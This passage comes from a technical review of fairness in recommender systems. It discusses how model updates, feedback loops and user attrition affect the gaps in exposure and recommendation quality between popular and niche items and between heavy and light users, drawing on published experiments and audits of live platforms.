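FADE adds a penalty for the gap to the error that fine-tuning minimises. A model cannot learn directly from a gap in nDCG, because a tiny change in a vector usually leaves the ranking as it was and so gives no hint of which direction is better. FADE uses a smooth substitute. For each interaction in a training batch, it takes the item the user chose and four random items, and estimates the probability that the chosen item would rank first. If d is the average probability for the favoured group minus the average for the other group, the penalty is

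−ln(1 / (1 + e^d))

multiplied by a strength λ. The penalty is 0.80 when d is 0.2, 0.69 when d is 0, and 0.60 when d is −0.2. It therefore keeps falling after the gap has closed and the other group has moved ahead. Yoo and colleagues also tried a version that is lowest when the gap is zero, but it made training unstable. They rely on the ordinary recommendation error, which usually favours the larger group, to pull the gap back towards zero. They prove that some value of λ achieves this, so the method depends on choosing λ well.

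The penalty cut the gap by about the same amount with either update method, 48.91% on average with fine-tuning and 47.60% with retraining. It lowered overall quality by 2.44% with fine-tuning but by only about 0.5% with retraining.

Quality fell by 3.37% for the favoured group and rose by 2.06% for the other, so more of the narrowing came from serving the favoured group worse. Since the gap halved, these averages suggest that the favoured group originally scored only about 12% higher. The gap between heavy and light users on Epinions was far larger, and it is unclear whether the same penalty could halve it with a similar loss in quality.

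### Heavy and light users across updates

Few replays follow heavy and light users separately. The most useful is *Self-Evolving Memory for Generative Recommendation* (2026), which divides Amazon reviews of video games, CDs and toys into five periods. It fine-tunes the generative recommender TIGER after each period and tests it on the next. It re-sorts users into five activity groups at every step and reports combined results for the two most active groups ("active") and for the other three ("inactive"). It also tests fine-tuning on the new data plus an equally large sample of old interactions.

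| Dataset | Training data | Active, first test | Inactive, first test | Active, last test | Inactive, last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | New only | 0.0440 | 0.0772 | 0.0299 | 0.0488 |
| Games | New and old | 0.0363 | 0.0792 | 0.0275 | 0.0551 |
| CDs | New only | 0.0188 | 0.0425 | 0.0211 | 0.0373 |
| CDs | New and old | 0.0148 | 0.0495 | 0.0221 | 0.0481 |
| Toys | New only | 0.0505 | 0.0903 | 0.0251 | 0.0672 |
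| Toys | New and old | 0.0388 | 0.0708 | 0.0145 | 0.0525 |

The scores are recall for lists of ten. Inactive users did better in every test, the opposite of the large advantage for heavy users in the earlier Amazon experiments. The test design probably explains much of this. TIGER uses at most ten past purchases, so a longer history adds little. Each user is also tested on a single next item, so heavy users no longer benefit from having more held-out items to match. "Active" here means the top 40% of users, not the top 5%.

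With new data only, the inactive users' lead shrank for games and CDs. For toys it grew slightly, because recall halved for active users and fell by only a quarter for inactive ones. Adding old interactions widened the relative gap on all three datasets. By the last test, inactive users' recall was 2.0 times that of active users for games, 2.2 for CDs and 3.6 for toys, compared with 1.6, 1.8 and 2.7 with new data only. The update method therefore affected the gap, but the experiment did not include full retraining and used a single random seed, so it cannot show how heavy and light users would fare under the two most common policies.

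Fine-tuning could also harm light users in a way this test would miss, because the test covers only people who came back and bought something. Heavy users appear in almost every batch of new data, but a light user may be absent for many updates while the model forgets them. In the example with γ at 0.5, a visit seven updates ago has less than 0.4% of the total weight. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (2025) found that fine-tuning a recommender built on a language model severely reduced quality across the whole user base over three updates, because the model forgot people's preferences.

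The forgetting can be very fast. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KuaiRecV2*, fine-tuned a generative model every day on data from the video platform Kuaishou and repeatedly tested it on the first day's interactions. The hit rate for lists of 50 fell from 39% after the first day to 18% after the second and 0.2% after the seventh. Keeping 5% of the old data raised the final figure to only 3.2%. The loss is less serious than it looks, because the benchmark removes videos after a week, so the model doesn't need to remember most of them. But it may also have lost information about the tastes of users who have not returned since. The benchmark cannot show whether light users lose more, because it includes only people with at least 100 interactions in the month.

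*Capturing User Interests from Data Streams for Continual Sequential Recommendation* (2025) comes closer by reporting separate results for dormant, new and active Gowalla users. However, it reports them only after the final update, so it does not show how the gaps between these groups change over time.

The choice between fixed and re-drawn groups matters for users as well as for items. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified about 48,700 users of the film site Douban by whether they often clicked on popular films, and 68% of them switched categories. Some of these switches are probably noise from users with few clicks, but groups fixed at the start would still soon be out of date. These groups reflect taste rather than activity, and heavy users may be more stable.

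### The item gap under repeated retraining

Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025) followed the item gap over a much longer period in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, using interactions from the book site Goodreads between 2007 and 2017. For every two-month window from 2009 onwards, they trained four recommenders on the previous two years of data and generated a list of 100 books for each user.

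The Gini coefficient of exposure gradually rose for all four models. Growth of the catalogue does not explain the rise, because Vaez Barenji and colleagues counted every book in the dataset in every window. A feedback loop from the models' own recommendations does not explain it either, because nobody saw those recommendations. The concentration of people's actual reading was fairly stable after 2012, while the models became more concentrated than the behaviour they learned from. Vaez Barenji and colleagues leave the reason open. Their account of matrix factorisation is inconsistent, since they describe its Gini both as levelling off after 2011 and as continuing to rise.

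### New items against old ones

Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*) compared new items with old ones. They trained models on the first half of a log and divided the second half into five stages, each with a new set of items. In data from the gaming platform Steam, games that arrived after the training period made up 51% of users' choices by the fifth stage. Matrix factorisation and LightGCN gave these games almost no places in their recommendations at any stage. ALDI, which is designed for new items and also uses the games' names and labels, gave them about 8% of places.

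The setup combines replay with simulation. The log determines what each user likes, but users can respond only to items on the model's list, and they are less likely to respond to items lower down. As in the earlier simulations, players have no other way to find a game, so a new game that is on nobody's list gets no clicks for the next update to learn from. The share of new items in users' choices was also bound to grow, because a game that arrives in the first stage still counts as new in the fifth.

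Guo and colleagues measure the gap by weighting exposure by when each item arrived. Among the old items on a list, the oldest gets the highest weight, because it has had time to build an audience. Among the new items, the newest gets the highest weight, to make up for its lack of data. The measure is

average weighted exposure of old items − average weighted exposure of new items

Suppose a list of five has old items A, B and C (oldest first) in positions 1, 2 and 4, and new items D and E (E is the newest) in positions 3 and 5. The old items have weights 3, 2 and 1, and the new items have weights 1 and 3. With the logarithmic discount, the score is 1.56 − 0.83 = 0.73, meaning the list favours old items. Swapping A and E changes the score to −0.80. The published scores must use some further scaling, since the formula gives at least 2.9 for a list of 20 old items and the highest published average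 is 0.77. They are therefore useful only for comparing methods.

A companion measure compares each user's score with the same score for that user's history, so a list full of old games counts as fair to someone who mostly plays old games. This sensibly allows for taste, but a user's history also reflects what earlier systems showed them.

Their own method, FairAgent, builds each list one item at a time. It learns from rewards for accuracy, for including new items, and for matching the balance of old and new in the user's history. Guo and colleagues tested it on Steam and two versions of KuaiRec, an older Kuaishou dataset. The results are averages over the five stages for lists of 20, with each model choosing from 1,000 candidate items per user:

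| Dataset | Model | New items' share of places, before → after | Hit rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Matrix factorisation | 0% → 13% | 0.53 → 0.51 |
| Steam | LightGCN | 0% → 16% | 0.53 → 0.45 |
| Steam | ALDI | 8% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.46 |
| KuaiRec, small | Matrix factorisation | 0% → 30% | 0.60 → 0.96 |
| KuaiRec, large | Matrix factorisation | 0% → 34% | 0.72 → 0.83 |

Guo and colleagues tested matrix factorisation and LightGCN with three existing methods for spreading exposure, and new items got no places in the recommendations. Methods that adjust for popularity may not be enough when an item has no interactions.

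On the video data, showing more new items improved accuracy, because people watched a lot of new videos and the standard models were missing them. On Steam, where tastes changed more slowly, it lowered accuracy by 3% to 15%. So whether closing the gap between new and old items makes recommendations less accurate seems to depend on how quickly demand moves to new items.

### Sudden changes when a platform switches models

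A gap can stay the same size while individual creators gain or lose nearly all their exposure. Patro, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Fairness in Two-Sided Market Platforms*, compared each item's exposure just before and just after an update, using lists of ten and counting every position equally. They tested three kinds of update, two on the 1,000 most reviewed grocery products on Amazon and one on New York businesses listed on Google Local.

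| Update | Items whose exposure changed by 100% or more | Share of all exposure that moved to other items |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: a different model | 84% | 96% |
| Amazon: same model, one more year of ratings | 69% | 78% |
| Google Local: distance added to the ranking | 99% | 98% |

The last column shows how much exposure moved from one item to another, calculated as half the sum of the absolute changes in all items' shares of exposure. Items in the middle column either at least doubled their exposure or lost all of it, since an item cannot lose more than 100%.

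The middle row is the most relevant to routine updates, because only the data changed. It still overstates the effect of a daily update, which adds far less than a year of ratings. The test covered only popular products, so it doesn't measure the effect on unpopular ones.

Patro and colleagues argue that abrupt changes are unfair to creators, who may lose their income or face more demand than they can handle. They propose spreading an update over ten steps. At each step, an optimiser picks every visitor's list so that total exposure stays close to a target partway between the old and new distributions. It also guarantees a minimum list quality, which rises from 10% of the best possible list's quality at the first step to 100% at the last.

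The largest single step was 11% to 13% of the full change, close to the ideal of 10%. Rolling out the new model to a growing share of users, which is common practice, had a largest step of 16% to 21% and left some users with the old recommendations for longer than others. Blending the old and new scores made 95% or more of the change in a single step in two of the three tests. A small change in scores can replace most of a top-ten list at once.

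The proposal assumes constant demand and no new items or users during the transition. A platform that updates every day would start the next transition before finishing the last one, unless each step took only a couple of hours. The proposal seems better suited to an occasional change of model than to routine updates.

### What a log cannot show

*Session-based Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that a click shows that a user preferred an item to the others on the same list, but not that the user preferred it to everything else in the catalogue. According to *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025), a model trained on logged clicks can also misjudge an item that usually appeared next to popular alternatives, or next to unpopular ones, even if it appeared as often as any other item.

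In a replay, a model that recommends a book the user never came across gets no credit, even if the user would have loved it. This favours models that resemble the system that produced the log.

Some logs are less affected. Goodreads had no algorithmic recommendations until 2011, so its earlier data reflect other ways of finding books. Vaez Barenji and colleagues saw no clear change in the data or in their models' behaviour when the recommendations arrived. However, Goodreads displayed them less prominently than many platforms do, and the researchers could not observe what the site recommended. In the small version of KuaiRec, Li and colleagues count about 4 million interactions between 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. These cover most of the possible pairs, so researchers know how a user responded to almost any video a model might pick. That makes FairAgent's improvement on the small KuaiRec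 data more convincing than a similar result on an ordinary log.

The missing choices matter most for the comparison between fine-tuning and retraining. On a live platform, a fine-tuned model learns mainly from reactions to its own recent lists. With γ at 0.5, the last four updates supply 94% of the weight. A retrained model also learns from much older clicks, many of them on lists from different models. Fine-tuning could therefore speed up the feedback loop, and the 14.79% advantage that Yoo and colleagues measured might shrink or reverse. No replay with fixed data can test this, because both methods receive the same clicks.

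## Do deployed platforms show the same pattern?

Deployed platforms show the same pattern only in part. On some live services, a small share of items receives most of the recommendations, and in a randomised experiment at an online shop, recommendations made sales more concentrated. But on the music service Deezer, algorithmic recommendations led people to less popular artists than they chose for themselves, and a small test found almost no popularity lift on three commercial music services. Few studies of live platforms take repeated measurements, so the upward drift in the simulations remains largely untested on real services.

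### How concentrated are the recommendations?

Outside researchers can rarely measure exposure on a platform, because the platform owns the logs. In an audit of the video site Dailymotion and the professional network LinkedIn, four researchers sent their analysis code to the platforms and got back only summary results. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the audit used PySyft, which runs outsiders' code without giving them direct access to the data, and OpenDP, which protects individual users by adding random noise to the results.

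The audit's figures come from 10 million recommendation records at Dailymotion and 70 million feed-ranking events at LinkedIn (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025, *Private Map-Secure Reduce*).

| System | Gini | Share of recommendations going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, main algorithm | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, second algorithm | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
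| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |

Wagh and colleagues describe LinkedIn's distribution as more equitable, but the two platforms may not be comparable. Dailymotion's figures are for videos. LinkedIn's data were feed impressions sorted into 18 industry categories, and it is unclear what the 0.31 counts. LinkedIn also required noise to be added to every result, while Dailymotion's staff approved each query by hand. Dailymotion can recommend one video to everybody, whereas a LinkedIn feed relies heavily on each member's contacts, which probably limits how far a single post can spread.

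Recommendation logs also leave out items the system never recommended. In the earlier ten-item example, dropping the four items that nobody saw lowers the Gini from 0.68 to 0.46. If the auditors counted only items in the logs, both platforms' figures understate the concentration across the full catalogue.

Dailymotion's two main figures, 75% of recommendations going to 10% of videos and a Gini of 0.68, are also an odd combination. The first figure implies a Gini of at least 0.65, and exactly 0.65 only if exposure is equal within the top 10% and within the other 90%. A Gini of 0.68 therefore leaves room for very little inequality among the other 90%, which would be surprising for a real video catalogue. The figures are probably best read as rough evidence of high concentration.

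Comparisons within one platform avoid some of these problems. LinkedIn's AI ranker was slightly more concentrated than its traditional one, but the margins of error overlap. Dailymotion's second algorithm was much less concentrated than the first, but it handled only videos with low scores for violent and sexual content, so the difference may come partly from the videos.

### Research models and commercial music services

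High concentration alone does not show that an algorithm favours popular items, since listeners might favour them just as much. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (Turnbull et al., 2022) uses popularity lift, which compares the popularity of recommended artists with that of the artists people already played. The team trained three research models on the listening histories of 3,000 Last.fm users, then created twelve accounts on each of Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Each account followed ten of a real Last.fm user's most-played artists and played one song by each. The next day, the team recorded the first ten new artists in the account's personalised mixes.

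| Recommender | Lift, using popularity on Last.fm | Lift, using Spotify's popularity score |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM, a linear model | 2.45 | – |
| Multi-VAE, a neural model | 1.98 | – |
| WRMF, matrix factorisation | 1.60 | – |
| Spotify | −0.22 | 0.00 |
| Amazon Music | −0.32 | −0.13 |
| YouTube Music | −0.12 | 0.06 |

SLIM's recommended artists were about three and a half times as popular as those in users' histories, and SLIM was also the most accurate of the three models. The commercial services recommended artists who were little or no more popular than those in users' histories. Turnbull and colleagues find this confusing, since they would expect a leading service to use models like the ones they tested. They suggest that the services draw on much more than listening history and process their lists in several stages.

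The test itself may explain some of the difference. Twelve accounts per service is a very small sample, and a service has little data on someone who has played ten songs. The research models' lift is measured against each user's whole history, which averages 585 artists, many of them obscure, while the commercial services' lift is measured against ten favourite artists, who are probably better known. The Last.fm popularity data date from 2016 at the latest, so artists who became famous later count as unpopular. Spotify's score avoids that problem, but it runs from 0 to 100, so a lift on that scale means something different from a lift in the share of listeners.

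The test therefore gives some reason to doubt that commercial services favour popular artists as strongly as research models do. It provides little evidence about the recommendations listeners get after years on a service.

### Recommended and self-chosen listening

Logs that record how a listener reached each song allow a comparison on real users. Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the guides*, studied 51 million plays by 8,639 paying Deezer subscribers in France during 2019. They separated songs that an algorithm picked, songs on playlists by Deezer's editors, and songs that listeners found themselves, for example by searching or playing their own playlists, which researchers usually call organic listening. About 79% of plays were organic, 14% algorithmic and 7% editorial.

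Villermet and colleagues divided the artists into four groups with equal numbers of plays, so the most popular group has 73 artists and the least popular has 166,869. The table shows each group's share of each kind of listening, calculated from their rounded figures.

| Kind of listening | Top 73 artists | Next 319 | Next 1,462 | Other 166,869 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 16% | 28% | 31% | 26% |
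| Organic | 26% | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| Editorial | 31% | 31% | 19% | 19% |

The algorithm gave superstars a smaller share of plays than listeners did when choosing for themselves, while human editors gave them a larger one. The same broad pattern held whether people relied mainly on algorithms, editors or their own choices. Most simulations would predict the opposite.

However, the table counts songs that people played for at least 30 seconds, not songs that Deezer offered, so it measures exposure only indirectly. The groups are also so broad that the table would look the same if an algorithm sent most of its plays in the last column to a few thousand of the 166,869 artists.

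Shakespeare and Roth (2021), in *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms*, summarise a similar comparison on Spotify, a 2020 study of artists' gender by Epps-Darling, Cramer and Bouyer. It found that listeners' own choices favoured male artists slightly more than Spotify's recommendations did. Although this study concerned gender rather than popularity, in both cases the recommendations were less skewed than listeners' own choices.

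Spotify's data on variety seem to show the opposite. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. The study represented each song as a vector, with songs that often share a playlist placed close together. It then scored each user by how similar their songs were to the average vector of everything they played, so a score near 1 means that the songs are all much alike. For the vast majority of users, recommended listening was less varied than organic listening.

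The Deezer and Spotify results can both be right because, as in the simulated online shop, variety per person and concentration across the whole market can change independently. Anderson and colleagues also counted editorial playlists as recommended listening, and on Deezer those playlists favoured more popular artists than the algorithm did.

The amount of listening may explain part of the difference in variety. A person with one recommended play scores 1, and two completely unrelated songs score 0.71, so a user with few recommended plays tends to look narrow. Anderson and colleagues found that the least active listeners were slightly less varied overall, but every activity level included some people with broad tastes and others with narrow ones.

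Varied listening was strongly associated with staying on the service. Among the least active users in July 2018, the share who left over the following year was 30 percentage points above the overall average for those with the narrowest listening and 5 points above it for those with the most varied. Anderson and colleagues caution that varied listening may not cause people to stay, because people who love music may both explore more and stay longer.

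### Why organic listening is an imperfect baseline

These comparisons treat organic listening as what people would play without recommendations. But if someone discovers a song in a recommended mix, saves it and plays it 50 times from their own library, the log records 50 organic plays.

Shakespeare and Roth measured how often Deezer listeners adopted recommended songs. They followed 2,701 people who joined in September 2017 and used the service regularly for about two years. They counted a song as adopted if the listener first heard it through a recommendation and later played it organically, giving less weight to songs that took many recommendations. By this measure, the most organic listeners adopted 25% of the songs the algorithm introduced to them, and the most algorithmic listeners adopted 9%. When Shakespeare and Roth assigned every play of an adopted song to its original source, all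 groups relied on recommendations more than in the raw logs, and the increase was largest for those who already relied on them most.

An experiment at Spotify provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned users to two groups. One group got podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and the other got the podcasts most popular with people of similar age and gender. The personalised recommendations changed listening mostly in the part of the app where they appeared, but there was evidence that they also changed users' organic listening elsewhere in the app.

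This can hide an algorithm's effect. If a service spent years promoting famous artists, its listeners' libraries will be full of them, and a new algorithm that recommends the same artists will seem only to follow people's tastes. The error can also go the other way if the algorithm introduced people to obscure artists they now play on their own.

A baseline from outside the platform avoids part of this problem. Villermet and colleagues compared their Deezer subscribers with 39 French radio stations. The average popularity of the artists the subscribers played was close to the middle of the stations' range. But only about 83% of the radio songs could be matched to the Deezer data, which probably makes the stations look more mainstream than they were.

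### What randomised experiments found

In a randomised experiment, the control group shows what happens without the recommender, so organic listening isn't needed as a baseline. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analyses one such experiment on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, the site showed one randomly chosen group of visitors a panel of products that other customers had viewed along with the item on the screen, and another group a panel of products that others had bought along with it. Most visitors saw no panel. The data cover 1.1 million visitors and about 82,000 products.

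Both panels increased the Gini coefficient for views and for sales, and the purchase-based panel increased it more. Lee and Hosanagar calculated the main results for product subcategories but found the same pattern for individual products. A group with few purchases spreads them over fewer products, which raises its Gini coefficient, so they drew 1,000 random samples from the control group to allow for its larger size.

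Individual shoppers did not buy or view a significantly narrower range of products. Lee and Hosanagar's analysis of which products people bought together suggests that the recommendation panels led shoppers to new products, but similar shoppers to the same ones. Simulations produced the same diversity paradox.

Visitors who saw a panel bought about 5% more products on average than those who did not. Sales of niche products rose in absolute terms, but sales of popular ones rose more. For example, if the panels raise niche sales from 100 units to 103 and popular sales from 900 to 950, the niche share falls from 10% to 9.8%. Small creators can therefore gain even as the relative gap widens, at least in the short run.

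This is good evidence that a common type of recommender concentrates sales, but weak evidence about the feedback loop. The system updated its model every three days with data from the whole website, and about three quarters of the visitors in the experiment saw no recommendations, so most of the new training data came from people the recommender had not influenced. The loop could be stronger on a site that shows the panels to everyone.

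In Spotify's podcast experiment, users with personalised recommendations played more podcasts, and each person's choices became less varied, but the group's became more varied overall. This result probably differs from the retailer's because Spotify's control group saw lists of popular podcasts, which concentrate listening by design, whereas the retailer's saw no recommendations. Personalisation may therefore widen the gap between popular and unpopular items when it replaces unaided browsing and narrow it when it replaces a bestseller list.

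Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week experiment with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, varying how Spotify chose songs for decade-themed playlists. Choosing the songs closest to a listener's taste, rather than the most popular ones, increased plays by 26% among people with narrow tastes and by 10% among people with broad tastes. They did not report how concentrated the plays were, but the result suggests that a service can have a commercial reason to recommend songs other than the most popular ones.

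### Public data and a service's own data

Many offline music results in earlier sections rely on listening records from Last.fm. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024), Matrosova, Louail and colleagues tested whether conclusions from such data hold on a commercial service. They repeated Lesota and colleagues' 2022 study of whether recommenders favour music from the listener's own country. The measure is the local share of recommended tracks minus the local share of what the person plays, averaged over users.

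On Last.fm data, NeuMF recommended less local music than people played in France, Germany and Brazil. ItemKNN, which recommends tracks similar to those a person has played, recommended more than people played in Germany and Brazil and slightly less in France. Matrosova and colleagues also trained both models on the records of 30,000 Deezer users from March 2019. With lists of ten tracks and the same country labels, both models recommended more local music than people played in each of the three countries.

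The Last.fm and Deezer audiences are very different. The Last.fm sample had only 254 French users, and their ten most-played tracks were mostly older songs in English by bands such as Radiohead and Portishead. The ten most-played tracks among Deezer's French users were recent, and most were by French artists. In Brazil, the share of local music was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm.

Several other choices changed the result, sometimes even its direction:

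- **Training data:** on Last.fm data, NeuMF recommended too little local music in Germany when it learned from users in all countries, and too much when it learned only from Germans.
- **List length:** in one test, NeuMF recommended too little local music on lists of 10 to 45 tracks and too much on lists of 50 to 100.
- **Labels:** on Deezer data, NeuMF favoured local music in Germany if the label was the artist's country of origin, and disfavoured it if the label was the country where the artist was mainly active.

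Local music is not the same as unpopular music, so these results do not show that the item gap would also reverse. But measures of the item gap are sensitive to similar choices, such as list length and the definition of the groups, so estimates from one public dataset may not carry over to a commercial service. Deezer's data are not neutral either, since they include songs that Deezer had recommended. The tests also used research models rather than Deezer's own recommender.

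### How much of the evidence covers change over time?

Most of these studies give a single result for the whole period they cover.

| Study | Service | Period | Compares different dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagh and colleagues | Dailymotion, LinkedIn | One audit | No |
| Turnbull and colleagues | Spotify, Amazon Music, YouTube Music | One day after the accounts' first plays | No |
| Villermet and colleagues | Deezer | 2019 | No |
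| Shakespeare and Roth | Deezer | About two years from September 2017 | No |
| Matrosova and colleagues | Deezer, Last.fm | One month; two years | No |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Online retailer | Two weeks in 2013 | No |
| Anderson and colleagues | Spotify | July 2018 to July 2019 | Yes |

In 2019, 16% of algorithmic plays on Deezer went to its top 73 artists, but that share could have risen or fallen steadily during the year. A single annual figure can hide such a trend, as can the cumulative measures discussed earlier.

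Anderson and colleagues compared the same users from month to month, but they measured the variety of each person's listening, not the concentration of plays across artists. Variety was fairly stable, as users' scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores the next month and 0.56 with their scores a year later. People whose listening became more varied had moved towards their own playlists and away from recommendations. This does not show that recommendations narrow people's tastes, because someone who wants more variety may choose to search for it.

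The Goodreads data from the previous section cover a much longer period and show no clear change after algorithmic recommendations arrived. This is only weak evidence against a strong feedback loop, because the site gave those recommendations little prominence.

The music and shopping data in the table are also old, dating from 2019 or earlier except for the test with newly created accounts, so they provide little evidence about generative recommenders. None of these live studies measures the exposure gap in those systems.

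## What happens over time to users who are served worse?

Researchers have proposed that when a recommender serves some users badly, over time those users might leave, everyone's choices might become more alike, the recommendations might become less useful, and the system might lose track of niche tastes. Most of the evidence for these harms comes from models, and the studies of real people are few and short.

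| Proposed harm | Evidence from models | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Badly served users leave | Equations and simulations | Survey answers, and live tests that average over all users |
| People's choices become more alike | Simulations | A two-week shopping experiment |
| Recommendations become less useful | Simulations | A 60-day Netflix experiment in which viewing rose |
| Niche tastes disappear from view | Offline tests | A study of 40 listeners |

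### How a badly served group can shrink

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) describe how poor service can drive away some users in a group, which then makes the service worse for those who remain. Their main example is speech recognition. A recogniser makes more mistakes with an unusual accent, so some people with that accent stop using it. The next version trains on fewer recordings of that accent and makes even more mistakes with it.

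In their equations, some users in each group stay after every round and some new ones join:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the model's error on that group rises. The platform then trains the next model to minimise the average error over the remaining users, so a smaller group has less influence on it.

In a hypothetical example, a recommender has one setting, between 0 and 1, for all users. At 0, the lists closely follow each person's own history, which is ideal for heavy users, and at 1 they follow what people in general like, which is ideal for light users. Each group's error is the square of the distance between the setting and the group's ideal, so the average error is lowest when the setting equals the light users' share of all users. An error of 0.25 makes 25% of a group leave, and 100 heavy and 100 light users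 join every round.

| Round | Heavy users | Light users | Setting | Heavy users who leave | Light users who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 0.38 | 14% | 39% |
| 2 | 530 | 283 | 0.35 | 12% | 43% |
| 3 | 566 | 263 | 0.32 | 10% | 47% |
| 4 | 609 | 240 | 0.28 | 8% | 51% |

In round 1, 300 of the 800 users are light users, so the model's setting is 0.375. The error for light users is 0.625², or about 0.39, and 117 of them leave. After 100 new light users arrive, there are 283, and the next model suits them less.

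Meanwhile, the platform's total users rise from 800 to 849 and its average error falls from 0.23 to 0.20. A company that looked only at these overall figures would see no reason to worry.

### When does the process stabilise?

If the example starts with 400 users in each group, both groups have an error of 0.25, lose 100 people and gain 100, so nothing changes. But suppose that by chance there are 404 light users and 396 heavy ones. The surplus of 4 then changes each round by a factor of

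share who stay + (effect of error on staying) × (effect of group size on error)

Here the share who stay is 0.75. An increase in error lowers that share by the same amount, so the effect of error on staying is 1. When a group grows by 1% at the other's expense, its error falls by about 0.005, so the effect of size on error is 0.5. The factor is 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the surplus grows from 4 to 5. The balance is stable only if the factor is below 1. If a fifth of users left every round for unrelated reasons and error had half as much effect on staying, the factor would be 0.675 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.925, and the groups would drift back to equal size.

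This is a two-group version of the condition that Hashimoto and colleagues prove for any number of groups. In their example, one group wants the answer −1, the other wants 1, and the model gives the average. With their retention rule, the factor is about 1.1, so the balance is unstable. If the model gives the median instead, no retention rule can make the balance stable, because the median jumps to the larger group's answer as soon as that group has one extra member.

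In another simulation, a classifier initially served two equally large groups about equally well. Chance differences upset this balance, and in most runs the classifier's accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

How far this applies to recommenders depends mainly on the last term, the effect of a group's size on its error. This effect is large when everybody shares a single setting. In matrix factorisation, each user has a separate vector, so groups compete only through the item vectors. Heavy users can also help light ones. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, adding heavy users with niche tastes to the training data improved recommendations for other people the most. If light users' recommendations improve as the number of heavy users grows, the loop weakens or disappears.

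On the other hand, the example counts every user equally, but in a real log heavy users supply more of the data. If each heavy user supplied four times as much data as each light user, the setting in round 1 would be 0.13 instead of 0.38, and 76% of light users would leave.

The model also keeps everyone in the same group permanently, so it leaves out the light users who would have become heavy ones.

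### Other loops, and slow changes in who stays

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by what a system's decisions change. They call the loop in which poorly served users leave a sampling loop, because it changes who supplies data. In other loops, the decisions change people's actual interests, the recorded measure of those interests, the outcomes the system observes, or which outcomes enter the training data.

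In one simulated sampling loop, a platform with 1,000 users either recommended a certain video to a user or didn't. Users who didn't get the recommendation left. Group 1 was more interested in the video on average than group 2. Group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed near that level. However, the simulation replaced each person who left with a newcomer who was more likely to belong to the larger group, as if people attracted others like themselves. Departures alone might have had a smaller effect.

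A loop can also correct a bias. In another of their simulations, the system at first underestimated group 2's interest in the video. Each recommendation produced new evidence of what people liked, and the error had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. So if a platform has poor estimates of a group's preferences, continuing to show the group items may improve those estimates, provided the group stays.

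*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) examines how long such changes take to appear. In its model, new users arrive at a constant rate, and the chance that someone leaves depends on the quality of their recommendations and on personal circumstances that the platform can't see. One group gets good recommendations and another gets poor ones. In one example, a new algorithm raises quality by 75% for the badly served group and lowers it by 6.25% for the well-served one.

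The total number of users rises for two periods, then declines, and falls below its original level in the seventh period. Ma's formulas imply that the badly served group eventually grows by a third, while the well-served group shrinks by 16%. Because the well-served group was three times as large, the platform ends up with 3.5% fewer users. The gain appears first because badly served users leave quickly, so better service soon increases their number. The loss takes longer to appear because well-served users leave slowly, even when they are treated slightly worse.

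Ma's model leaves out learning. A group's size has no effect on the quality of its recommendations, so the model can't show whether a badly served group would get worse service as it shrank. It does show that a short experiment can give the wrong answer about retention, and Ma thinks even a 150-day test may be too short.

### Do light users actually leave?

Hashimoto and colleagues collected some evidence from people, though not about recommenders. They trained simple systems to suggest the next word as someone types. The training data were tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. They then paid 1,000 people to retype ten tweets each in one of the dialects, rate their satisfaction, and say whether they would keep using the system.

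The test compared ordinary training with distributionally robust optimisation, which ignores examples with small errors and gives extra weight to those with large ones. This protects a badly served group without anyone having to identify it. With the robust method, median satisfaction among people typing African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly among people typing Standard American English.

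These answers support the idea that better service makes people more willing to stay, but nobody actually left; Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the later rounds by putting the answers into their equations. They also assigned participants to a dialect, which the participants did not necessarily speak.

Live platforms do observe real departures, and recent experiments confirm that recommendations affect them:

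- *Coarse-to-fine Dynamic Uplift Modeling for Real-time Video Recommendation* (2024) reports that a new model at Kuaishou raised the share of users who returned the next day by 0.034% and the share who returned within a week by 0.038%.
- *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a small change to the ranking model of a Chinese video platform. It raised seven-day retention by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in another.
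- *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. The platform added predictions of whether people would come back to an item, and the number of active users rose by about 0.1%.

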